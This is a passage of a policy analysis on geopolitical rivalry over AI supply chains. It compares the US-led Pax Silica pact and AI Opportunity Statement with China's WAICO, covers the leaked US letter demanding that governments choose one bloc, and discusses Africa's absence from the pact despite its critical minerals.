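| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Main subject | Supply chains and economic security | AI policy and investment |
| On regulation | No position on AI rules | Favours pro-growth rules |
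| On unfair trade | Dumping, overcapacity, excessive dependencies | Only a general reference to fair competition |
| On protecting technology | Cooperation in enforcing each government's policies | No commitment |
| Effect of signing | Makes a government a Pax Silica signatory | Does not make it one |

The statement is the easier of the two to sign for a country that trades heavily with China, because it leaves out dumping, dependencies and the protection of sensitive technology. It may be harder for a government that wants strict AI rules. In presenting it, Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to ProKerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

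The actual wording is milder. The signers support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", and almost any government could claim that its own rules do so. The verbs are as noncommittal as those in the declaration ("support", "plan", "seek", "endeavor"), and the text does not bar a signer from passing a strict AI law.

The passage on joint exports, which has received too little attention, describes a group of governments that would sell AI systems to "partner countries", a term the statement does not define. Poorer countries could gain if competition or export finance made chips and data centres cheaper, but the exporting governments would have chosen the suppliers.

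In all, 35 parties signed. Most reports call them nations, but Japan's Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) refers more carefully to 35 "countries and regions", including Japan. Tanner and colleagues count the United States and 34 others, also 35 in total. The UAE Foreign Ministry's *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the Emirates as joining 35 countries, which would make 36 if taken literally, but this looks like loose wording.

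Middle East AI News reported that every Pax Silica member signed the statement, which would mean that 11 of the 35 signatories came from outside the group. They included Estonia and Bahrain, whose ambassador signed although his country was not a member. nasser.bh's *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026), an official Bahraini account, presents the document as an agreement between Bahrain and the United States, with Helberg signing for the American side. Middle East AI News also wrote that Pax Silica had grown to 35 members, which contradicts its report that Bahrain had not been admitted.

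Africa's absence from the declaration is more certain than its absence from the statement. The State Department published the full list of the statement's signers on 26 June, according to MLex. The participants' own announcements and the press reports name no African signer, but they leave about nine of the signers from outside the pact unidentified, and the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the statement omits the names. An African government may therefore have signed the statement, but that would not have made its country a signatory of Pax Silica.

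### Money announced and money spent

Congress appropriates US government money by law, and a department then commits it (or "obligates" it) through a grant or contract before paying it out. Most of the money Washington announced for Pax Silica in 2026 had not visibly been obligated.

| Project | What Washington announced | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | Older funds available for part of it; no public total for commitments or payments |
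| Pax Pass cargo scheme | Up to $50 million | Applications closed on 20 August; no confirmed award by 17 November |
| Foundry School | Partnership with Stanford University | Curriculum still to be written in June |
| Kazakh economic security zone | A joint zone for mineral security | Plan only in June |
| Philippine industrial hub | A 4,000-acre site | Site chosen; legal terms in dispute in May |

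The Pax Silica Fund is the largest of these. On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" in foreign assistance to the fund, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The money is for mining and processing critical minerals, and for infrastructure and factories that support chip supply chains. The department hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would also contribute.

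Congress had approved at least some of the fund's money, but for an older programme. Tanner and colleagues explain that the fund repurposes money from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) examined federal records and could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or how much the department had obligated or paid out. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet, but it links to the official documents and is careful about what they prove. It also found that a Senate committee had asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica. The request appeared in the committee's explanatory statement for the 2027 budget, and that statement is not law.

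Even if Washington spends all of it, $250 million is small for this industry. Chinese companies invested about 480 times as much in foreign mines between 2023 and 2025. The fund could not pay for a whole supply chain, but it could finance studies and pilot projects or attract other investors to a refinery.

The $50 million for cargo tracking comes out of the same fund, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Helberg called the tracking scheme Pax Pass at the summit, while the U.S. State Department's funding notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), describes a "Silicon Highway". The descriptions are similar enough that these are almost certainly parts of one project.

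Pax Pass is meant to let trusted shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals through customs faster. A shipper would submit the usual customs data, such as cargo manifests, and could add commercial invoices. An AI system would check the data for anomalies and give the shipment a risk score. It would then compare X-ray images and photographs with the declared contents, looking for the wrong goods, quantities or densities. Shippers whose goods passed could join a register of trusted companies and use a customs "Fast Lane". A cryptographically signed log would record each step up to the destination port, so a buyer could check where the goods came from and who had handled them.

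The State Department wants the system to replace a "strategic competitors'" logistics platform that it considers insecure. This is probably LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed platform for sharing shipping data. The pilot would start in Panama and, if it worked, expand to other partner economies. Bureaucracy Times raises sensible questions about who could see the commercial data, how shippers could correct the AI's mistakes, and what would happen to companies left off the trusted list. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law.

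Only American companies, non-profits and universities could apply for the money. Panama would get a customs system and training rather than a grant, and the department expects someone other than the US government to pay for the system after the pilot. According to the notice, the scheme will bring deals for American companies and jobs for American workers. Panama might still benefit if its ports attract more high-value cargo, but a government that signs in the hope of American aid should know that the money goes first to American organizations.

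The notice also lists 21 priority economies, none of them African. Four of the 21 (Indonesia, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam) had not signed the declaration, while Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Germany and the Netherlands had signed but were not on the list. Their omission may partly reflect old drafting, since the notice still refers to sixteen partner economies. The notice allows for other signatories to benefit in the second phase.

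The department described the $50 million as "pending availability of funds", and the federal grants website listed expected funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that this discrepancy does not prove the money was missing. The department planned to make one to three awards, with a start date of 30 September. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify a recipient, a financial commitment or the start of any work, although an award could exist without appearing in the records it searched.

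In June the Foundry School was a planned training programme for engineers, entrepreneurs and manufacturing managers in Pax Silica economies. Helberg said at that month's summit that the State Department would sign a memorandum with Stanford to develop a curriculum that institutions in those economies could adopt. The school could matter to newer members, because a chip factory needs skilled workers as well as capital. Jewish Insider's account gives no budget, student numbers or opening date.

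### The Philippine hub

The most concrete project is in the Philippines. On 16 April, the day Helberg announced the country was joining, the State Department outlined plans for an Economic Security Zone in New Clark City, north of Manila. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* calls it the initiative's first infrastructure project. Washington wants the 4,000-acre site (about 16 square kilometres) to become an industrial hub for semiconductors and other advanced manufacturing.

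Supporters think foreign investment could help the Philippines move into more valuable stages of production. The country has nickel, copper, cobalt and chromite, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs expects the United States to seek such minerals there. The hub could show whether Pax Silica can bring factories to a mineral-producing country or will mostly secure its ore for factories elsewhere.

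Among the opponents, a coalition of Filipino scientists and technologists argued that the Philippines would keep supplying raw materials while the profitable manufacturing stayed abroad. Environmental groups raised concerns about water, electricity and industrial waste. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade undersecretary, replied that foreign companies would have to cover the social costs of their projects without extra government subsidies. No company had yet built any of the factories, and much depends on the terms the government negotiates with each investor.

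The more immediate worry for farmers and fishing communities was land. Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas, a national farmers' organisation, called the zone a "massive sellout" and said it would speed up the conversion of farmland and displace people who depend on farming and fishing. It also feared for food supplies around New Clark City.

The dispute over jurisdiction began on 18 May, while Helberg was visiting the site. Joshua Bingcang heads the Bases Conversion and Development Authority, the Philippine state agency responsible for New Clark City. He said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippine government had refused both requests. Left-wing members of the Philippine Congress said that special legal arrangements for foreigners could violate the constitution.

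A week later, Helberg denied on X that Washington had sought diplomatic immunity and said his earlier remarks had been "taken out of context". He said the American aim was to give investors legal certainty and predictability. A State Department spokesperson later declined to directly address the contradiction between his two accounts.

The two accounts conflict on immunity, but less clearly on American law. Helberg's explanation does not rule out the request for American law that Bingcang described, since a government that wanted legal certainty for its investors might well ask for its own law to apply. Bingcang also had a domestic reason to stress that Manila had stood firm. Whatever Washington asked for, Philippine officials maintained that the zone would remain under Philippine law.

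## July and August 2026: China's rival organisation and the American demand to choose

Three weeks after the second Pax Silica summit, China launched its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai, and eight more had signed by the end of the month. Ten of the founders were African, including South Africa. In mid-August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not belong to both groups.

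Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, nearly five months before the first Pax Silica signing, so it did not start as an answer to the pact. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces it to AI governance principles that Beijing proposed in 2023. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year after Li's proposal, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China probably chose the ceremony's date more to fit its World AI Conference, held every July, than to respond to Washington. President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference the day after the ceremony.

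### What the agreement provides for

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. Under Article 2, WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal with AI's risks together.

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. It will run a platform to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, and help members build skills. Members are also meant to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards so that their systems work together. The other functions are scientific cooperation, open-source development, support for the UN's work on AI governance, and cooperation with other international organisations.

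The matching platform is the closest WAICO comes to offering a commercial benefit, and China has far more to sell through it than any other member. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether it will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. The concern is reasonable, because most members have limited technology of their own and would be choosing among systems built by others.

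WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also set up working groups and admit observers. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. Members try to reach consensus first, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides.

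With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if everyone present voted, a proposal could pass with as few as 14 votes. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 rounds up.) If all 29 voted, a proposal would need 20 votes, so the ten African founders could together block any decision that went to a vote. If all 37 signatories voted, the 13 African ones could do the same, because a proposal would need 25 votes and the others have only 24. African governments rarely vote as a bloc, and China will have influence as host and main sponsor. But Magliveras describes no Chinese veto, and the voting rules give African members more formal power than any Pax Silica signatory has over that pact.

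Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The UPU sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council will set the amounts and may also consider economic development and ability to pay. Founders therefore signed with some idea of their share of the budget but without knowing its size. WAICO can also earn money from cooperative projects and accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, which may not distort WAICO's purposes. This safeguard matters because Chinese AI companies are obvious potential donors.

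The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras, writing on 24 August, treated this as still to come. He worries that WAICO could start with three members, a quorum of two and decisions carried by a single vote. A single vote would be enough only if the other country present abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. But he is right that an organisation designed for dozens of countries could have very few members in its first months.

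A member can leave WAICO with at least a year's notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has told TechCentral that WAICO carries no binding commitments. This is roughly right for a country that has only signed, which under general treaty law must only avoid defeating the agreement's purpose. A country that ratifies takes on real but modest obligations. It must pay its dues and observe the notice period, but none of the provisions Magliveras describes requires it to buy Chinese technology or pass particular AI laws.

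That could change if the Council adopted binding rules on AI. Magliveras thinks it might, and that the UN, whose own AI bodies cannot make binding law, might then build on WAICO's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Binding rules look a long way off. SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

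### The founders and the eight that followed

SESEC's list counts Russia as Asian. Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, counted 12 Asian founders, which is consistent with placing Russia in Europe:

| Region | Founders, 16 July | Signed 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
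| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms the eight later signatures. Most of the eight sent ambassadors or other diplomats to sign, while Brunei and Togo sent ministers.

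Several African governments attached some importance to the founding. Ethiopia's technology minister, Belete Molla, signed in person (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*), as did Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications (ART, *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*). The Chinese embassy in Lesotho publicised Lesotho's membership on social media (Lesotho Tribune).

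The Congo on the list is the Republic of the Congo (Brazzaville). The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, had not signed, and neither had Nigeria or Egypt. Africa is well represented among WAICO's members, as TechCentral says, but about three-quarters of African countries had joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica by August.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China's 1.4 billion people make up much of that population. The estimate is also a poor measure of technical capacity, because no WAICO signatory except China is a major producer of advanced chips or AI models.

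Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, which issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. The membership only partly fits, because Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran signed, but India and the United Arab Emirates, also BRICS members, had joined Pax Silica instead.

### Two different kinds of organisation

WAICO and Pax Silica are rivals for governments' loyalty more than for the same work:

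| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that governments must ratify |
| Purpose | Securing the minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure behind AI | Wider access to AI, skills, shared rules and standards |
| Who decides | No voting rules; Washington leads | Council of all members |
| Money | US foreign assistance, with $250 million announced | Members' dues, gifts and project revenue |
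| What members may gain | A better chance of American technology, investment and projects | Training, joint research and help finding suppliers |
| Who can join | No published criteria; private talks with Washington | Any state, subject to Council approval |
| How to leave | No procedure | At least a year's notice |

WAICO is more open and has a firmer legal basis, but Pax Silica's participants, including Taiwan, have the more valuable technology, since they design and make most of the world's advanced chips. Neither had delivered much by August, and WAICO was not yet operating.

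For a country that exports ore, the difference in what Pax Silica and WAICO cover matters more than the difference in their legal form. WAICO's listed functions do not include mining, refining or electricity. A member might get cheaper AI services or training for its engineers, but it would have to seek a refinery or an offtake agreement elsewhere. China could still finance a refinery in a WAICO country, as it has done in many places without WAICO.

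### The State Department's draft letter

Reuters described the letter on 17 August in a report that TechCentral republished. The State Department had addressed it to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, who include Pax Silica members and some other governments. South Africa had not signed the statement, so the letter was not addressed to it.

The letter urged governments to "choose deliberately" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and ruled out combining it with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that its point was "you can't have it both ways" and that countries that also joined Beijing's framework would be excluded from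 the American coalition.

Three days later, TechCentral wrongly attributed the line about being part of everything to "the US declaration". The line comes from the draft letter and does not appear in the declaration that governments signed. The error makes exclusivity look like an original term of membership, when US officials were proposing to add it eight months later.

The letter also claims that signing entails more than the non-binding declaration supports. Signatories made a political commitment to cooperate, but did not agree to stay out of other organisations. Some of the letter's addressees, such as Bahrain and Estonia, had not signed the declaration. For them, the letter was a warning about a condition they would face if they applied.

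The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department intended to send it or whether officials might amend it first. The department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The leak may still have served Washington's purpose, since it let every government on the list know what US officials were thinking without committing the department to a policy. It also gave those governments a reason to wait, because they did not need to answer a letter that Washington had not acknowledged.

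### Kazakhstan in both, Singapore in one

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, according to Reuters, and it is the only name on both SESEC's list of 37 and the list of Pax Silica signatories. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the June summit. Three weeks later Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Because such a senior official signed, Kazakhstan is unlikely to have joined both groups through an oversight.

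Kazakhstan had good reasons to want both. It lies between Russia and China and has critical minerals that the United States wants. Five other former Soviet states in the RCC, a regional communications body, were WAICO founders, according to the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Staying out of WAICO would have set Kazakhstan apart from Russia and most of its Central Asian neighbours. Joining Pax Silica brought plans for an economic security zone with the United States.

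The double membership set off "alarm bells" in Washington, Reuters reported, but punishing Kazakhstan would be awkward. In June the State Department had celebrated it as the first Central Asian country in Pax Silica and a source of important minerals. Expelling it would weaken the initiative's mineral supply, and the declaration has no procedure for expulsion. But letting it stay would show other governments that they could ignore the letter. The Kazakh embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. On 20 August, TechCentral still described the country as a member of both.

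Kazakhstan may have a way around the problem. The letter refers to "membership", and a country that signs a treaty does not normally become a full party until it ratifies. Kazakhstan could keep its signature on the WAICO agreement, put off ratification and tell Washington it had not yet joined. Washington might not accept the distinction, because China's foreign ministry already calls all 29 signatories founding members, but both sides could find it convenient.

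Singapore belongs to Pax Silica but not to WAICO, though some have claimed it belongs to both. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica in December 2025, and it is not among WAICO's 29 founders or the eight countries that signed later in July. Some people may have mistaken attendance at the World AI Conference, which drew representatives of more than 100 countries, for WAICO membership.

### Southeast Asia's divided membership and Beijing's reply

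Southeast Asia shows how hard it would be to enforce the American demand. By August, seven members of the regional bloc ASEAN had signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica, while Thailand and Timor-Leste had joined neither. No government in the region had signed both, so the letter would not have forced any of them to leave a group immediately, but it would have prevented members of one group from also joining the other.

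Southeast Asian leaders have long insisted that nobody will force them to pick sides. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, expects the new pressure to make that harder. In NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), he says the two powers have pressed the region before but are now "much more prepared to do so publicly". He argues that framing membership as a binary choice could push governments into decisions that displease one side or the other. Public pressure is probably the letter's main drawback for them, because a quiet refusal is easier to manage than a public one.

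The letter is also hard to reconcile with Washington's plans for the region. Indonesia and Vietnam, both on the State Department's list of priority economies for Pax Silica assistance, signed the WAICO agreement in July. If the department applied the letter's reasoning strictly, it would have to drop both countries or explain why a WAICO member could receive Pax Silica aid but not join Pax Silica.

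China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that the American approach would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". On 19 August Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China "firmly opposes taking sides and camp-based confrontation" on AI, TechCentral reported. Lin added that every country had the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and development needs.

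The WAICO agreement is consistent with that position, since Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no political test. But Beijing gives up little by keeping membership open, because China is not in Pax Silica and gains from every American partner that also joins WAICO. It gains less from letting foreigners use its best technology, and Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese AI models. Such limits would undercut WAICO's promise to make AI available to all. China's licensing of rare earths also shows that it is willing to use supplies as leverage when its interests are at stake. Lin's statement is a fair objection to the letter, but it is not a reliable guide to how China treats countries that depend on it.

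### Do the memberships really conflict?

The Pax Silica Declaration does not bar its signatories from joining WAICO, and Magliveras describes no WAICO rule against signing the Declaration. Any incompatibility therefore has to come from what governments agree to do under the two texts.

Pax Silica and WAICO come closest to conflict over suppliers. Pax Silica signatories say they need to reduce "excessive dependencies" and want trusted data centres and networks, whereas WAICO's platform would help members find AI technology, much of it presumably Chinese. A signatory that used the platform to fill its public data centres with Huawei equipment would be acting against the spirit of the declaration. The conflict would come from the purchase rather than from WAICO membership, since a government could buy the same equipment without joining and members could choose to buy nothing.

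Sensitive technology raises a similar problem. WAICO promotes joint research and open-source development, while Pax Silica signatories see a need to protect sensitive technology from "undue access". An engineer who gave Chinese colleagues access to restricted American chips through a WAICO project could break US export controls. Training civil servants or sharing open software normally would not. Export controls already distinguish between buyers and uses, so Washington has a more precise tool than a ban on WAICO membership.

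China could also argue that a WAICO member which joined American-led controls was discriminating against fellow members, because WAICO's purposes include a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI and Pax Silica favours trusted partners over others. Article 2 states a general purpose, so the complaint would be more political than legal, but Beijing could still make it to Kazakhstan, which hears the opposite argument from Washington.

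Technical standards could create a legal conflict later. WAICO members intend to align theirs, which does not contradict the Pax Silica Declaration because the Declaration does not call for common standards. But if WAICO's Council adopted binding standards that only Chinese systems met, a country in both groups would be legally obliged to follow them, even if they conflicted with its non-binding Pax Silica intentions. This possibility is Washington's best reason to worry about WAICO membership itself, though no such standards exist and a third of the members could block them.

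The letter's word "duplicative" is harder to defend. Pax Silica is about the physical supply chain, while WAICO is mostly about using and governing AI. WAICO overlaps more with the AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories plan to explore joint exports of AI systems and favour light regulation. Two groups offering AI technology to the same developing countries are competitors, but those countries can usually deal with both.

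The US official told Reuters it was difficult to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up for a Chinese initiative with "a competing vision for AI". This argument has some merit. If Pax Silica members begin to share information about weak points in their supply chains, or coordinate export controls before announcing them, they will want to know that nobody is passing the details to Beijing. A government's decision to join WAICO might indicate its loyalties.

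It is a weak sign, though. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS with China and Russia, and Washington admitted both to Pax Silica. The United States has also approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which gives China far more computing power than Kazakhstan's participation in WAICO could. Reuters describes the American aim as starving China of resources, but leaving WAICO would not stop Kazakhstan from selling minerals to China. To limit those sales, US officials would need to offer Kazakhstan other buyers and somewhere else to refine its ore.

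The conflict between the two memberships was therefore mainly political in August 2026. Washington could still give it practical consequences, because it controls the Pax Silica Fund, decides which projects to support and licenses exports of American chips. A government that wanted funding, project support or chips would have reason to take the letter seriously, even if the declaration allowed both memberships.

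## Why no African country had signed by August 2026

The most likely reason no African country had signed is that Washington did not ask any to join. It sought their minerals through separate deals, including one it signed eight days before the first Pax Silica summit. The State Department handles admissions in private, so this explanation is inferred from its other dealings with African governments and from which other countries it admitted. The evidence is weaker for explanations based on Chinese influence or African reluctance to take sides.

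### Was any African government invited?

South Africa has addressed the question most directly, but its answer was vague. TechCentral concluded from minister Malatsi's replies that nobody had asked the country to join. But Malatsi said only what the government would do "should we be approached", and he might have said the same after a private approach that came to nothing.

Kenya would have been an obvious country to invite. In February 2026 its information minister, William Kabogo Gitau, announced talks with the United States on data centres, electricity, fibre-optic cables, financing and "integration into the American AI stack". Munga (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes these talks in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* and suggests "potential Kenyan participation in Pax Silica" as part of a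 wider technology agreement. This wording suggests that Kenya had no known invitation. Munga concludes that American AI diplomacy had "bypassed the African continent entirely".

Published accounts of the December summit list no African government among the participants. More than a dozen "affiliate" countries took part in June, but reports do not name them all, so an African delegation could have attended.

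On 4 February 2026 the State Department hosted its first Critical Minerals Ministerial in Washington, where more than 50 countries discussed a preferential trading bloc for minerals, as Lyla Latif wrote for openDemocracy. Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo were among the African participants, according to Foreign Policy's *What Will the U.S. Critical Minerals Summit Mean for Africa?* (2026). The department was therefore willing to discuss minerals with African governments less than two months after it launched Pax Silica, but it apparently did not use the meeting to sign any of them up.

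On 1 August the US special envoy Sergio Gor publicly invited Bangladesh, which is better known for clothing than for chips, to join Pax Silica. No African country has received a similar public invitation, which makes a secret one less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The lack of an invitation is the best-supported immediate cause, but it doesn't explain why Washington invited Kazakhstan and El Salvador before Kenya or Congo.

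### Chip plants, investors and American allies

Kazakhstan, Argentina and the Philippines had all joined by June with minerals to offer and no advanced chipmaking. A lack of chip factories could therefore explain Africa's absence from the founding summit, but not its absence after June.

Lack of money is a slightly better explanation. Norway and the Gulf states brought capital that no African government could match. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) reports that African AI start-ups received $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the venture capital invested in AI companies worldwide. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) puts the continent's share of the world's data centres at 2%. These figures make African countries unlikely sources of capital or compute. But Washington admitted El Salvador, which was not a major investor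 in AI either.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* suggests a different pattern, in which signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States depends less on them as export markets. The report counts a country as having defence ties if it hosts or gives access to an American military base, has a framework agreement on defence cooperation, or has a defence pact.

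The theory fits the early members well, especially Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. But the bank's list seems to predate the June summit, since it omits the Netherlands and Panama. The chart therefore probably also omits Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and is the hardest case for the theory.

A lack of defence ties also doesn't explain why every African country stayed out. Djibouti hosts the main American base in Africa, and Kenya gives American forces access to an airfield. Morocco has close military links and a free-trade agreement with the United States. All three would probably meet the World Bank's definition, so they could have joined if defence ties were enough.

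Washington may have seen Africa as a region to stabilise rather than as a supply-chain partner. At the press briefing after the December summit, Helberg listed four pillars of the State Department's economic security strategy, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI*. One was securing supply chains, but he mentioned Africa under another, stabilising conflict zones "from the sub-Saharan Africa to the Middle East". The remark is weak evidence, because it puts the Middle East in the same category, and Israel, Qatar and the Emirates all signed.

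### What Africa contributes to the supply chain

Minerals are the obvious reason to include Africa. The continent produces 23 critical minerals, and 36 of its countries produce at least one, according to ACET (2025), an African economic think tank. A few countries are especially important:

| Mineral | Main African sources | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of Congo | About 76% of world mining |
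| Copper | Democratic Republic of Congo, Zambia | More than 4 million tonnes of combined output projected by 2026 |
| Manganese | South Africa, Gabon | World's largest and second-largest producers |
| Platinum-group metals | South Africa, Zimbabwe | Most of the world's known reserves |
| Graphite, lithium, nickel | Mozambique, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe | Significant reserves |

The copper projection, which would equal roughly a sixth of the world's mined copper, comes from the Payne Institute's *A Strategic Framework for U.S. Engagement in Africa's Critical Minerals*. The manganese ranking comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

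Estimates for the same mineral can differ a lot. The IEA puts Congo's share of cobalt output at 76%, while the Payne Institute says only "over 50%". Latif puts the country's share of cobalt reserves at about 70%, but may have confused reserves with mining, because the figure is so close to Congo's share of mining. ISS Today's *Critical minerals and tech dependency* (2025) reports that 30% of the world's critical minerals come from Africa, but does not specify whether this is measured by weight, value or reserves.

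Most cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries, so Congo is more clearly important for batteries than for chips. That might explain why it was not an obvious founding member of a chip pact. But American officials valued the Philippines' nickel, which has similar uses.

Countries that supply a mineral also have less bargaining power than their market share suggests. The World Bank concludes that raw materials are "rarely sufficient" to offset developing countries' dependence on the major AI powers. Most of Congo's cobalt, for example, goes to Chinese refineries, so a deal with Congo alone would not give Washington a usable supply.

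### The deals Washington made instead

Most American agreements on African minerals are with one country at a time. They are at different stages:

| Partner | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | First chance for American and allied companies to make offers on listed mining projects | Signed in December 2025 |
| Angola, for the Lobito railway | $553 million American loan for a line from the copper region to the Atlantic | Loan signed in December 2025 |
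| Kenya | Investment in rare earths and other minerals, with processing in Kenya | "Nearing" agreement in June 2026 |
| Zambia | Health agreement that Washington linked to critical minerals | Stalled as of June 2026 |

The Congo agreement followed American mediation in the country's conflict with Rwanda. Congo and Rwanda signed a peace deal in Washington in June 2025, and Congo and the United States set the mineral terms in a separate partnership agreement on 4 December. ISS Today described the June deal as giving the United States access to lithium in exchange for military help against the M23 rebels, which makes the exchange sound more definite than it was. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls the peace deal only "an initial ceasefire", and investors would need more than that to build refineries in eastern Congo.

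The Lobito Corridor runs from the Angolan port of Lobito, on the Atlantic, to the Congolese border, where it joins the railway to the copper and cobalt mines. Planners also want a branch to Zambia. The line gives mining companies a shorter route to the sea than trucking their metal to ports in southern or eastern Africa. The American loan, from the government's development finance agency, is more than twice the size of the Pax Silica Fund. Better transport will not by itself keep African minerals out of Chinese refineries, because ships can carry them from Lobito to China.

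Kenya's proposed agreement is closer to Pax Silica's purpose. President William Ruto said the aim was to process the minerals in Kenya rather than export them raw, according to *Kenya, US Advance Critical Minerals Partnership* (2026), a short Africa.com report. The report values the deposits at more than $60 billion, but that is an estimate of what lies in the ground, and a mining company would have to spend a great deal before earning any of it.

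Munga blames the link with minerals for complicating Zambia's health agreement. A government in Zambia's position might reasonably ask what else Washington would attach to a pact on minerals and AI.

These deals show that Washington had other ways to get access to African ore. They also match the 2025 US National Security Strategy, which calls for a shift from aid to trade and investment in Africa and favours "capable, reliable states committed to opening their markets". The United States obtained preferential access to mining projects through its deal with Congo, without offering the pledge on AI technology that trusted partners receive under the Pax Silica Declaration.

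But a bilateral deal does not normally keep a country out of the pact. Munga notes that the United States had signed Technology Prosperity Deals, non-binding agreements on AI and other technologies, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. All four have also signed Pax Silica. No African country had signed either kind of agreement. The preference for bilateral deals therefore explains how Washington could do without African members, but not why it didn't combine the two approaches in Africa as it did elsewhere.

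The timing of the Congo agreement is the best evidence that the separation was a choice. American officials were finishing a minerals partnership with Congo, the world's leading cobalt producer, in the same weeks that they were preparing a summit on mineral supply chains, so they can hardly have overlooked the country. The rush that Bean described may have left little time to add Congo in December, but it does not explain why Congo was still absent in June.

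### China's head start

Chinese companies have built much of Africa's digital infrastructure, and their government has backed them with large sums. Munga reports that Beijing pledged $50 billion at a 2024 summit with African leaders, part of it for 20 digital infrastructure projects and a digital technology centre. Okolo reports that Huawei promised over $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. Okolo also cites an estimate that Chinese firms were funding new power capacity in 15 African countries and the United States in three, with Chinese firms funding ten times as much capacity.

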